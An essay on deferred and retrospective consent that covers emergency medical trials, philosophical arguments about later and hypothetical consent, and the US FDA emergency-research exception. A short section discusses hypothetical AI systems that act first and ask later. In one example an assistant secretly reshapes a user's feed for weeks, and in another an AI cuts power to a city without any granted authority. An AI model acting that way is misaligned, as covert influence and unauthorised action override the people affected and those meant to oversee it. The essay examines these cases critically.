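# When a powerful AI may act on people first and seek their consent afterward

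## What does it mean to act first and ask afterward?

Retrospective consent is agreement sought from a person after an intervention on them has begun or ended. Medicine and research on human beings normally require prior consent, which a person gives before the intervention begins. Doctors and researchers make a few exceptions. In emergencies there is often no time to ask, and in some psychology experiments asking openly would ruin the result. An artificial intelligence (AI) that could act on people faster than anyone could consult them, or without their noticing, would raise the same issue on a larger scale.

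A British trial of care for neck injuries is a mild example of acting first and asking afterward. Ambulance crews have two ways to keep people who may have hurt their necks still on the way to hospital. Some crews strap the patient to a rigid board or mattress with head blocks, tape and often a hard collar. Others use head blocks and rolled blankets, which allow a little movement. Nobody knows which is safer. If a car knocks a cyclist unconscious, the crew can enter her in the trial at the roadside, where a computer program picks one of the two methods at random. Some time after she wakes in hospital, a researcher gives her a leaflet. The leaflet, the University of Warwick's *Patient Information Sheet* (2025), tells patients like her that the ambulance staff decided on their behalf because nobody could seek their consent at the time, and that they can now decide whether to stay in the trial.

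Researchers call it deferred consent when they enrol a patient in an emergency and ask later whether the patient will stay in the study and let them use the data. Norman Fost and John Robertson first described it in 1980. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) reports that some people prefer the term "research without prior consent", because "deferred" suggests that the usual permission is merely late.

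### What consent does, and when it counts

Consent changes what one person owes another, even though the act itself may be the same with or without it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses the example of someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. Until you agree, he owes it to you not to take the car. Your agreement removes that obligation, so he no longer wrongs you by driving off. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, writes that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games.

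This power has limits. Renzo points out that taking the car may still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and your family badly needs the car that week. You also cannot release the traveller from a duty he owes to somebody else, so you cannot consent to his taking your neighbour's car.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent must be informed, voluntary, and given by someone with the capacity to decide. How much information a person needs is disputed. On the usual account, a patient must hear and understand everything relevant. Millum and Bromwich (2018) think in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that she needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person wants permission to do.

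Voluntary consent cannot be coerced. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Medical practice tends to be stricter. Many ethicists doubt a patient's consent if she fears that her own doctor will look after her less well if she refuses, even when the doctor never hinted at this. This is presumably why the Warwick team tells patients more than once that refusing will not affect their care.

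Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe capacity as the ability to understand the information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. Very ill people often cannot do this. In one British intensive care trial, only 2.6% of participants could give informed consent before the researchers assigned them to a treatment.

At the roadside the cyclist meets none of these conditions. A few days later she may meet all of them, and her answer to the researcher can then be valid consent, but it is still unclear what she would be consenting to.

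### People who decide in the patient's place

If she is still too ill to answer, researchers turn to a surrogate, a person authorised to decide for someone who cannot. In British trials with adults, this person may instead be a "consultee", who only gives an opinion. ICNARC's *T4P Consent Training Slides* (2024), written by a British centre for intensive care research, instruct staff to approach a relative or close friend, who need not be the next of kin, and ask what the patient would probably have wanted. If there is no such person, hospital staff can fill the role. According to DREEAM's *How do we gain patient consent in research?*, from an emergency research team in Nottingham, this is often a senior doctor or nurse who is independent of the study. Once patients regain capacity, the team asks them directly and withdraws anyone who does not agree as soon as it is safe.

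An ethics board is an independent committee that must approve research on people before it begins. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and the British call it a research ethics committee. The board judges the study's plan before the cyclist's accident, so it knows nothing about her. Countries differ in what the board must check before it lets researchers start without anyone's consent. Its approval means that outsiders with no stake in the trial have looked at the risks, which protects her but does not count as her permission. Strictly, the surrogate's answer is not her permission either, because a friend can at best estimate what she would say.

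### Three requests under one name

When the researcher finally sits down by the cyclist's bed, there are three things she might ask for.

One request is for permission to continue. The Warwick team wants to question patients during the hospital stay, at discharge, and 30 and 180 days after the injury. If the cyclist says no, the questionnaires stop. Her answer works just as prior consent does, because it covers questions not yet asked. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury* lists "consent to continued participation" among the other names for deferred consent, and it is the accurate name for this request.

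Another is permission to use what the team has already collected, which may include notes on how the crew immobilised her and how she fared. She can still have a say in any analysis yet to be done, because the team will delete whatever identifies her if she asks. But the team warns patients that some research may already have used their data, and that nobody can undo that.

People can refuse to continue in a study but still let researchers keep the data already collected, and some researchers plan for that. Under the protocol for a study of severe burns, *Multicentre, longitudinal, observational cohort study to examine the relationship between neutrophil function and sepsis*, staff may take blood from a child on the first two days and approach the parents within 48 hours of admission. If the parents refuse any further part, the researchers ask separately whether they may keep the early samples'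 results and the clinical data. If the parents refuse that too, the researchers destroy everything. The European Union's rules on clinical trials make a similar distinction. Under the chapter *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, an investigator who has started in an emergency must seek consent to continue, and must tell anyone who declines that they have a right to object to the use of the data.

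The remaining request is for the cyclist's approval of what the crew did at the roadside. A computer chose whether they used the straps or the blankets. She may think this was fine or outrageous, but it has already happened, so her answer can't prevent it. The Warwick team does not list this approval among the things it seeks consent for.

In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned that some review boards were approving emergency studies under a procedure called deferred consent. Researchers told participants or their representatives afterward what had happened, then asked them to ratify the participation and agree to continue. Ratification is approval, by whoever was entitled to decide, of an act already done without authority. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent; Proposed Rule* (1995), the FDA held that such ratification "is not genuine consent", since the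 person had no opportunity to prevent the experimental treatment. That reasoning is hard to fault for treatment already given, but it does not apply to the agreement to continue, because a participant can still prevent what has not yet happened.

Critics of deferred consent object that researchers ask patients about using their data or staying in the study but never about entering it, although permission to enter is arguably the main purpose of consent (summarised in Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2013, *How experience makes a difference*). Philosophers use a separate term, subsequent consent, for consent to a completed act that is supposed to make that act permissible. They disagree about whether it exists. Eric Chwang has defended it, while Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, is sceptical.

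### Being glad, forgiving and keeping quiet

People often thank someone who acted without asking, and their thanks can be mistaken for consent. In ordinary use, thanks express an attitude, whereas consent exercises a right to decide. Suppose the cyclist says, "Thank goodness you did that." She is endorsing the act, probably in large part because of how she feels now. If the same treatment had left her with a worse neck, she might have been furious, but the crew had no permission in either case. She could also be thankful for the treatment and still object to having been made part of an experiment. Chwang, however, considers tying subsequent consent to gratitude to make the idea easier to defend, so the distinction is disputed.

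Forgiveness differs even more from consent. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on forgiveness, a victim can forgive someone only if the victim sees that person as having done something wrong or bad. When consent works, the person who gave it has not suffered that wrong at all. Renzo illustrates the difference with *Les Misérables*, in which Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver, and the bishop lies to the gendarmes that it was a gift, then forgives him. The bishop never had the chance to stop Valjean from wronging him and could only pardon the theft afterward. If the cyclist tells the researcher "I forgive you", the researcher should not record that as approval. A person may also condone an act, which means disapproving of it but putting up with it.

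Silence is the hardest case to classify. A patient who holds out an arm when the nurse comes with a needle has consented, because everyone understands the gesture. Without such a convention, some ethicists object, treating the mere absence of protest as consent is a fiction. The neck trial is close to a borderline case. If a patient turns down the questionnaires, the team would still like to follow her through her hospital records, and it will stop only if she objects. If she has read the leaflet and says nothing, she has arguably made a choice, but she hasn't if she was too tired to read it.

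Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if someone could have asked. Renzo discusses a case by the philosopher Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane threatens a porch while its owner is abroad. His neighbour Katya cannot reach him, but she knows that people generally want their porches to survive, so she could reasonably go into his garden and prop it up. Renzo agrees that she should, but he denies that this is consensual, because her action depends on her estimate of what the owner wants and not on what he has decided. She would do the same thing if he had decided on a whim to keep everyone off his land.

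### When the one who acts is an AI

Katya has a general idea of what people like, and a machine might have a far better one. A powerful AI, as the term is used here, is a system that can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, predict well how people will respond, and influence what they think. An ambulance crew can act without approval for a few minutes at a time, but it cannot predict the cyclist's later opinion very precisely, and it is unlikely to be around to influence her when she forms it.

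The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes a possible case in which patients refuse an operation that highly reliable algorithms or language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, predict they will be glad to have had. If Renzo is right about the porch, even a perfect prediction is not consent, and these patients have refused. The problem is worse when whoever is acting can also influence the person affected. In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar (2024) asks how we can respect the wishes of someone we have a lot of control over, such as a child we are babysitting, when we can manipulate any sign of those wishes, even by accident.

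An AI might act first in three different kinds of situation. The simplest is emergency help to one person. For example, a system that monitors a man who lives alone might detect that he has collapsed, unlock his front door and send his medical history to the ambulance service. When he recovers, versions of the cyclist's three questions arise: whether the system may go on monitoring him, whether the hospital may keep his medical history, and whether the system was right to unlock the door.

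Hospitals already face a milder version of this problem. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) discusses AI that records video and sound while staff resuscitate a child, when the parents can hardly give meaningful consent. One proposal is for hospitals to settle the rules in advance and notify families afterward. The paper criticizes this proposal for addressing institutional process but leaving out trust between families, clinicians and the technology in the room. Notifying parents also isn't the same as asking for their consent, since they learn about the recording but have not yet had a say.

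Hidden influence on beliefs or conduct is different because it may shape how the person later judges it. Suppose an AI assistant judges that a user is developing a gambling habit, and for some weeks it secretly changes which articles and adverts he sees. Asking him first would have defeated the purpose. Psychologists face the same problem in deceptive studies, some of which begin while the participant is in a corridor waiting for what she thinks is another experiment. Researchers may debrief participants afterward, telling them what was hidden and why. But by the time the assistant tells the user the truth, it has been influencing him for weeks, and this may have partly shaped his verdict on what it did.

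Finally, an AI may take an action that affects a whole population. Say it runs a national power grid, detects an attack and cuts off one city for a night to save the rest of the network. Nobody expects a government to get every citizen's consent before changing the traffic rules, but a government has public authority to make that decision, and the AI has no such authority unless somebody has granted it. Individual consent cannot replace that authority, because a resident who is happy with the blackout cannot waive what the AI owes to the family next door. The city council could vote the following morning, but by then the power would be back, and the council could only approve or condemn what had already happened.

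## Can consent given afterward make the earlier act permissible?

### A parent's wager

Parents send unwilling children to school and to the dentist, usually expecting them to see the point one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1972 paper *Paternalism* made that expectation part of a moral argument. Dworkin defined paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. Children can't yet make fully rational decisions, so their parents may restrict them, and sometimes must, but Dworkin thought this power had a moral limit. He held that a parent who restricts a child makes a wager that the child will later recognise the restriction as wise. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

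Dworkin did not treat an adult's later approval as permission to coerce her. Some earlier philosophers had argued that adults reason badly too, so forcing them to do the sensible thing doesn't really oppose their will, because they would do it themselves if they were rational. Dworkin saw no benefit in disguising interference this way.

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Rosemary Carter (1977) looked for a necessary and sufficient condition for justifiably coercing someone for her own good, and based it on the person's actual consent. Donald Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the core of the condition, which is that the person must have agreed explicitly beforehand, agree explicitly afterward, or be disposed afterward to agree if someone asks her or tells her something relevant.

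That last clause broadens the idea considerably. Suppose a woman knocks a glass out of her flatmate's hand because she sees that it holds weedkiller. He is furious, and she moves out without explaining. He would have calmed down at once if she had told him, so he seems to meet Carter's condition, although he never agrees. Carter wanted to rely on actual consent, but a disposition that nobody ever triggers is hard to distinguish from hypothetical consent.

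### Why most philosophers rejected the idea

The idea that later consent can make an earlier act permissible soon fell out of favour. Eric Chwang set out to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), where he says that philosophers by then discussed it only in passing and rejected it.

The most basic objection is that nobody can consent to the past. Peter Gardner, writing about education in 1983, observed that consent, like permission, concerns the present or the future. Van De Veer made a similar point about rights. If you can give up a right, you have it until you do. If someone overrides it on Tuesday and you give it up on Thursday, you still had it on Tuesday. Denying this seems to require Thursday's decision to cause something two days earlier. Tziporah Kasachkoff uses the example of theft, which Gunderson (2008) repeats in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*.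 If a thief takes your property and you later approve, he has still stolen it, and you cannot turn the theft into a loan.

Gunderson also has an argument that does not depend on any puzzle about time. Your right to refuse treatment protects you because a doctor knows beforehand that she may not treat you without your agreement. If you could waive the right afterward, neither of you would know until then whether she had violated it. The right would be weakest against a doctor who feels sure that the treatment will do you good, even though it ought to stop such a doctor.

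Other objections concern what can happen after the act. Van De Veer pointed out that the person might be killed before consenting, by a car for example, so the rightness of the act would depend on luck. Kasachkoff asked about someone who becomes grateful for an intervention and then comes to regret it. If every change of mind counts, the act could become permissible and then wrong again. And if only the later opinion matters, someone could make any act permissible by brainwashing the person into approving of it.

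Joel Feinberg objected with the case of a woman who eventually falls in love with the man who raped her and says that she now consents to what he did. Feinberg answered that her forgiveness cannot change history. A theory on which her later feelings made the rape permissible would have a serious problem.

### Chwang's defence

Chwang had a particular reason to want later consent to justify an earlier act. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Duty Against Paternalism*, he argued that we protect people's freedom by intervening in their lives only with their consent. But unconscious patients can't consent before treatment, so a doctor must either leave them alone or rely on paternalism or hypothetical consent, both of which Chwang considers less reputable than actual consent. If consent can come afterward, the doctor may not need either justification.

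For nearly every objection to later consent, he finds a matching problem for prior consent and concludes that the objection can't be decisive, because everyone agrees that prior consent works.

Chwang first defines consent as not minding. The person considers what someone did, or is about to do, and decides not to press charges or demand compensation. He gives the example of a graduate student who cited one of his unpublished drafts in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and he said so. He denies that consent is gratitude, because people consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant when they would rather go to their own. They can also be glad of things they never consented to. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just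 crawled inside, you may be delighted and still demand that he pay for the bag.

Chwang rightly concludes that later consent is coherent, since it is possible not to mind something that is already over. But Van De Veer doubted that having this attitude on Thursday could affect what somebody had a right to do on Tuesday; he never denied that people can have it. If a lender writes off a debt a month after it fell due, the borrower no longer has to pay, but he still broke his promise to pay on time. Likewise, a patient who gives up her claim to compensation may settle what the doctor owes her from then on without making it true that he had permission when he acted.

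Chwang does better against the lightning objection. He distinguishes judging an act factually, by how things actually turn out, from judging it evidentially, by what you could reasonably expect. If you save a drowning child who grows up to be another Hitler, a utilitarian who judges factually will say you acted wrongly, while one who judges evidentially will say you acted rightly.

Chwang accuses the critics of switching standards, since they judge later consent by what happens (the factual standard) and prior consent by what the person acting could expect (the evidential standard). Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but someone tricks the surgeon into believing that she agreed. By the factual standard, the surgeon operates without consent, so bad luck can undermine prior consent too. By the evidential standard, he does nothing wrong. But then neither does a rescuer who has every reason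 to expect consent and never gets it because lightning kills the man he rescued.

The accusation is fair, and it defeats the lightning objection. But the reply has a drawback. Chwang acknowledges that on the evidential standard the consent itself strictly speaking confers no power, because the rescuer's authority comes from his good grounds for expecting it. The rescuer is then in much the same position as Katya, who propped up her neighbour's porch because she knew what owners generally want. The rescuer also cannot check for consent as the deceived surgeon could. The surgeon was wrong about something that had already happened, and could have found out by asking the patient again, but the consent the rescuer expects does not exist yet.

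Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an act. We can't just go by the last thing they said before it began, because a patient may have refused while sober the day before and agreed while drunk a moment before. Feinberg had suggested going by the person's most voluntary decision. Chwang doubts even this, and imagines a creature that loves its red hat but, in the only five lucid minutes of its life, orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. He has no solution, and thinks that people who accept only prior consent still need one. But the timing makes a practical difference. A surgeon can ask the patient again just before operating and act on the answer. Afterward, the patient has the rest of her life to reconsider, and by the factual standard nobody could be sure until she died whether the surgeon had acted permissibly.

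Chwang says that an opinion someone held before being brainwashed counts for more than the one she held afterward. This doesn't distinguish children raised in a cult from children raised well, because neither group had an earlier opinion. For these cases, he looks at how the approval came about. A brainwasher bypasses the person's capacity to reason, whereas a pedestrian you drag back from a dangerous bridge can still think it over and decide that you were wrong. Chwang does not specify which causes invalidate an approval, so his account gives little guidance about an AI that nudges someone's opinions over several months.

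Chwang's treatment of rape is the weakest part of the defence. He imagines a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, and who justifiably believes that they always change their minds afterward. Chwang suggests that our intuitions about this case may mislead us because we picture the women as welcoming the act afterward, which is not the same as consenting to it. He says that if a woman still did not welcome the act but did not mind it either, "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all", a conclusion few readers will accept.

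Chwang's better reply is that sex needs special rules. If a woman agrees on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, a man who goes ahead on Tuesday rapes her. We conclude that in sexual matters a refusal at the time typically outweighs consent at some other time, not that prior consent is worthless. Chwang contrasts this with an agreement to sell a collection of Beatles albums, where the seller's change of heart deserves less protection. The special rule rescues the theory from Feinberg's example, but how much of the theory is left depends on how many other refusals outweigh later consent.

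### The man on the unsafe bridge

Chwang thinks later consent explains a famous example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that a public officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill, who otherwise opposed coercing adults for their own good, said that the officer may seize the man and turn him back. Chwang's explanation is that the officer can confidently expect the man to consent a few minutes later.

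The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives a rival explanation that stays closer to Mill. The man does not know about the danger, and Mill assumes that he does not wish to fall into the river. Weak paternalism permits interference only when the person's decision is defective, for example because of ignorance or delirium, while strong paternalism also permits overriding a fully voluntary choice. The officer is a weak paternalist because he holds the man back only long enough to tell him about the bridge.

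These explanations give different verdicts if the man is still angry once he has heard the reason. Perhaps he enjoys danger, or thinks that nobody may lay hands on him whatever the reason. By Chwang's factual standard, the man never gave the consent that was supposed to authorise the officer. According to The Victorian Web, the man's anger makes it wrong to stop him a second time, but it was still right to stop him once, as long as the officer did not know that he would object. That is surely the better verdict. Chwang can reach it with his evidential standard, but then permissibility depends only on what the officer reasonably believed, not on the man's actual answer.

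Suppose instead that the man knows the bridge is rotten and wants to cross anyway. The officer knows him well and is certain that by evening he will no longer mind having been stopped. If expected consent were enough, the officer could seize him. Mill would have let him go, because he thought that only the person himself could judge whether his motive was worth the risk. In Mill's original case, the officer could act because the man did not know of the danger and nobody had time to tell him. The example is therefore poor evidence that later consent can make an earlier act permissible.

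### A surgeon who predicts correctly

In an example from Sun, a man with a broken nose agrees to surgery to make it work properly again, and tells the surgeon clearly that he does not want any cosmetic changes. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting who will like the results of plastic surgery, makes the changes anyway. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose. He may even say that he would have agreed if he had known how it would look. Sun holds that the surgeon seriously wronged him, and that neither his happiness nor his decision not to press charges changes this.

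Chwang could answer that the patient is merely glad, like the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it. But Sun gives another version, in which the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. He now has the attitude that Chwang identifies with consent, so on Chwang's view the surgeon apparently did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since the patient only got over his anger.

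Chwang's obvious reply is to extend his special rule about sex to surgery, so that there too a refusal at the time outweighs later consent. Two examples from Tom Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* suggest that he would have to extend it much further. Alfred has long wanted an earring and has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but he calls it off on the morning of the appointment. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and will later say it would have been fine to go ahead. Bethany told a man last week that he could cut across her lawn, but yesterday she took this back because she wrongly believes he stole her favourite garden gnome. He can prove who did, so he knows she will later say he could have crossed.

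It would still be wrong to pierce Alfred's ear, and it would also be wrong to walk across Bethany's lawn, even though that is a minor matter and not an intimate one. Dougherty thinks this is because a general rule that a person's present refusal counts best serves everyone's interests. He rejects some simpler explanations. Ignoring a refusal doesn't always cause anyone a horrible experience, since Bethany might be away from home when it happens. Autonomy alone doesn't explain the wrong either, because someone who acts on your decision from last week is still acting on a decision of yours.

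Dougherty makes an exception for people who are not in a suitable state of mind when they refuse. If a patient agrees to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on. Sun disagrees because she thinks pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, and that people tend to underestimate the force of these reasons beforehand.

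Some philosophers have defended later consent with cases in which a patient was confused when she refused. A delirious patient pulls at her drip and says no, but once her mind clears, she approves of the drip. She has had two conflicting wishes, and she also has a preference about which should prevail. On this account, respecting her autonomy means following that third preference, even though she forms it only as she recovers. This is probably the most attractive version of the idea, since it explains why her later opinion deserves more weight than her earlier one. It does not justify what the cosmetic surgeon did, because his patient refused with a clear head. The doctor treating the delirious woman also still has to guess what she will prefer.

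Sun's suspicion of later approval draws partly on Elizabeth Harman's 2009 work on the problems with "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. People often infer "I should do it" from "I'll be glad I did it", but the inference can fail even if the gladness is reasonable. Suppose a drunk taxi driver makes a woman miss her flight, and she meets her future husband while waiting for the next one. She may be glad for the rest of her life that she missed the flight, but this gives her no reason to think the driver was right to drink. Similarly, Sun says, a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that came about only because someone seriously wronged her.

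Others accept for the sake of argument that later consent can make an act permissible, but still blame a doctor who relies on it when she could have asked first. She can only guess what the patient will say, and if she guesses wrong, she will have treated him as though his decision did not matter. Like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, she is at fault for the risk she took, even if the patient later consents. The argument is convincing within its modest limits. It does not apply to the ambulance crew, who had no chance to ask the cyclist. It also gets weaker as the guesses get better, so it would have little force against a machine that was almost never wrong. Sun's example does not have this weakness, because her surgeon wrongs the patient even though his prediction is correct.

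The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main reasons given for requiring informed consent, and most of them require the consent to come first. Consent protects patients from neglectful or overconfident doctors, but only if they can refuse in time. It also guards against domination, but a doctor who operates without asking has already imposed her will. Later consent can do more for trust, since a patient may well trust a doctor who comes back, explains everything and asks what he wants next more than one who never mentions what she did. He can also let her off paying compensation, which is roughly what Chwang's account of not minding describes. But the surgeon who changed the nose needed permission before he operated, and the patient can't supply that permission afterward.

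### What the patient would have said

Almost everyone agrees that doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. If her later consent isn't what makes this permissible, the natural alternative is her hypothetical consent. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) defends a limited version of this answer against two common objections.

One objection is Renzo's point about the porch, that hypothetical consent is no consent at all, just as water that would have been here in other circumstances does not help you if you are thirsty.

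The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion presumably because she wants to go on living and there are people and projects she cares about. These already seem like good enough reasons to give her the blood, so the doctor doesn't need to appeal to her hypothetical consent.

Enoch answers this second worry with a comparison from science. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist who wants to explain what the substance did inside a cell may need to know only that it was soluble, not which structure made it so. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, because she felt a duty to her family or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all these cases, and only because she would have agreed, then her hypothetical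 consent matters after all. Enoch thinks this reply is less promising when the question is what someone would have agreed to if he had been rational. That question may already be about what there is good reason to do rather than what this particular person would choose.

To answer the objection that hypothetical consent is no consent, Enoch compares several patients who need blood. Two are unconscious and would have refused if awake. One is terrified of needles, and the other is a Christian Scientist who, in Enoch's example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Enoch is confident that the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic. Since both would have refused, what they would have said cannot alone explain the difference.

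Their later feelings can't explain why it is worse to override the believer's refusal than the anxious man's, either. Even if he would be relieved when he wakes, she might not be horrified. Enoch points out that her religion might forbid her to receive blood without teaching that it is bad to have received it. She could then be perfectly happy afterward, and it would still have been worse to override her commitment than his phobia. The man sees his fear as an affliction and would probably like to be rid of it, whereas she identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, so a doctor who acts against it is attacking something close to the core of who she is.

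Enoch concludes that people use "autonomy" for two different concerns. One is what he calls nonalienation, being able to live by your own deep commitments, and the other is sovereignty, having the last say. His example of sovereignty is a daughter who, out of concern for her father's health, won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitments about salt, but if he insists, the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes fully satisfy nonalienation, because a doctor can follow a patient's commitments without hearing from her. It can't satisfy sovereignty, because once you have made a decision that is yours to make, what you would have decided in other circumstances doesn't matter.

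This explains the puzzling cases better than later consent does. The man with the broken nose was awake and had decided, so he was sovereign over his nose, and it doesn't matter what he would have said if he had seen the result. An unconscious patient is not making a decision that the doctor could override, so Enoch thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way and the doctor can concentrate on what the patient cares about. But if she carries a signed card refusing blood, she has already made a decision, and a doctor who gives her blood overrides it. Enoch also thinks sovereignty matters so much in sex and politics that hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent in either. A ruler who governs in line with everyone's deepest commitments is still a dictator if the people have no say.

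Enoch's account also has difficulties. He discusses Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it while he was away. You should not borrow it, even though he would have consented. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what a wiser version of the person would advise others to do to him as he actually is. For an unconscious patient, this means asking what she would want doctors to do when they cannot consult her, rather than whether she would say yes if she were awake. He is also unsure whether doctors should give blood to an unconscious believer who would have given in to the fear of death and asked for it, since her hypothetical consent counts in favour of the transfusion but her faith counts against it.

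A more practical difficulty is that the rescuers may know nothing about the person. According to Gunderson, hypothetical consent makes most sense when doctors know the values of a patient who was once able to decide. They can sometimes also rely on what is normal in their society, where most people who arrive unconscious at an emergency ward would want life-saving treatment. When they cannot know what someone would have wanted, they can only do what they believe is best for her, and in his view her consent is then no longer relevant. Ambulance crews are often close to this position, since they would have treated anybody the same way, even though they say that this patient would have agreed.

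It is also easy to assume that other people share our values. Dworkin, who asked which restrictions fully rational adults would accept as insurance against their own mistakes, warned that disagreements about values could pass for disagreements about what is rational. His own example shows how easily this happens. A man knows the car accident statistics but says that fastening his seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin was inclined to call this irrational, partly because the man would admit after a bad crash that the inconvenience had not been so great. The Victorian Web replies that the man may simply dislike seat belts more than other people do, or care less about the risk. Dworkin's safeguard was to put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and require them to choose the least restrictive way of achieving their aim, even at great expense.

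Hypothetical consent is therefore a better justification than later consent for emergency care, but it covers only what the patient would have wanted. The cyclist would almost certainly have wanted the crew to protect her neck. It is less obvious that she would have wanted a computer to choose the method at random, and the crew could not find out.

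## What must be shown before emergency research may start without consent?

Hypothetical consent can justify treating an unconscious patient, but it is a weak basis for experimenting on her, because nobody knows whether she would have agreed to take part. Regulators have therefore had to decide what else could justify such research.

### Why researchers often cannot ask first

A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, and lasting brain damage can begin within minutes. Her husband may be beside her, but he is giving chest compressions, and paramedics will not interrupt him to explain a randomised trial. *Emergency research without prior consent in the United States, Canada, European Union* describes the requirement to get consent first as a major barrier to cardiac arrest trials.

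People who are bleeding heavily after a crash or a shooting are often in shock. They may have no phone or identification, so the ambulance crew doesn't know whom to call. Stroke is less clear-cut. Some patients are awake but cannot speak or understand speech, and drugs that dissolve clots work better the sooner a patient gets them. But doctors can still give these drugs a few hours after the stroke begins, which often leaves time to call a relative.

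Asking earlier rarely helps, because nobody knows who in a city of a million people will have a cardiac arrest next month.

If a country banned research on people in this state, doctors would still treat them, but with less idea of what works. According to the FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), ethical worries about such research are why much emergency treatment became standard without a proper trial. When researchers tested some of these treatments, they found them useless or even harmful.

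For example, doctors treated head injuries with steroids for more than 30 years. In 2004 the CRASH trial, which randomised about 10,000 patients, found that 21% of those given steroids died within two weeks, compared with 18% of those given a placebo. A ban on trials without consent would have left unconscious patients exposed to steroids while preventing anyone from finding out what the drugs were doing.

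### How the United States rule came about

American researchers relied on deferred consent until federal officials objected to it in 1993. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which announced the rule that replaced deferred consent, mentions a complaint that emergency research had been at a standstill since mid-1993. In July 1995 the federal health department let one study, on cooling patients' bodies, go ahead without consent. The FDA proposed a general rule that September.

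The great majority of the about 90 comments were favourable. Most of the 16 opposing comments came from individuals who thought that nobody should ever waive informed consent. Some mentioned Nazi Germany, and others mentioned the American radiation experiments on people who had not consented. The FDA published the final rule on 2 October 1996, and it took effect a month later.

The FDA based its reply to the critics on the Belmont Report, a statement of research ethics by a US national commission. The report divides respect for persons into two duties: to let people decide for themselves if they can, and to protect those who can't. The second duty applies to an unconscious patient, so researchers owe her extra protection in place of a choice.

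Some critics complained that people who object to this kind of research would have no way to opt out. The FDA suggested medical bracelets that record a refusal, and advance directives for patients already in hospital. It added that people in emergencies seldom direct their own care anyway. This last point is weak because an emergency doctor chooses the treatment she thinks is best for her patient, whereas researchers in a trial may assign treatment by chance, and partly for the sake of future patients.

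### Who may be enrolled, and in what kind of study

The US regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR, 21 CFR 50.24) is still in force. An ethics board must find that a study meets every condition and document each finding. A doctor who is not taking part in the study must agree. The FDA must also authorise the study in writing, which makes it harder for a hospital's board to approve a trial by its own colleagues without proper scrutiny.

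Suppose a company wants paramedics to test a new clotting drug on people bleeding heavily after accidents. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a study must be necessary to find out whether the drug is safe and works. These conditions keep researchers from using the exception when a good treatment already exists. They also exclude some useful research. The British neck trial would probably not qualify, because many people with a suspected neck injury are in no danger of dying.

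Getting consent must also be unfeasible. The patients must be too ill to give it, the paramedics must need to give the drug before they could get a surrogate's consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. These conditions prevent researchers from enrolling people without consent when they could have asked them. If the company wanted to test its drug on people who bleed during planned heart surgery, it could ask every patient the week before surgery, even though only a few would turn out to need the drug.

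Taking part must offer the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other evidence. The risks must be reasonable given how ill the patients are and what doctors know about the standard treatment and the new one. Without these conditions, researchers could use unconscious people purely for the benefit of others. A study that only measured how quickly the body clears the drug would not normally qualify, and the FDA expects companies to do such early studies on people who can consent. The rule does allow placebos, so half of the patients in the clotting trial might get salt water on top of their usual care, but enrolling still gives each patient a chance of receiving the drug.

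The board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. If the company could get a reliable answer from patients who were awake or had a surrogate with them, it would have to enroll only those patients.

### Trying to reach the family

The study plan must define the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment must be given to work, and base its length on scientific evidence. The investigators must commit to trying to contact each patient's surrogate within that time and, if feasible, to asking for consent before they go ahead. If the clotting drug works for up to three hours after an injury, a team that gives it after ten minutes without trying to phone anyone would have to justify that choice. The investigators must report their efforts to reach surrogates to the ethics board. The board must also approve a consent form in advance,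 for use whenever there is someone to ask.

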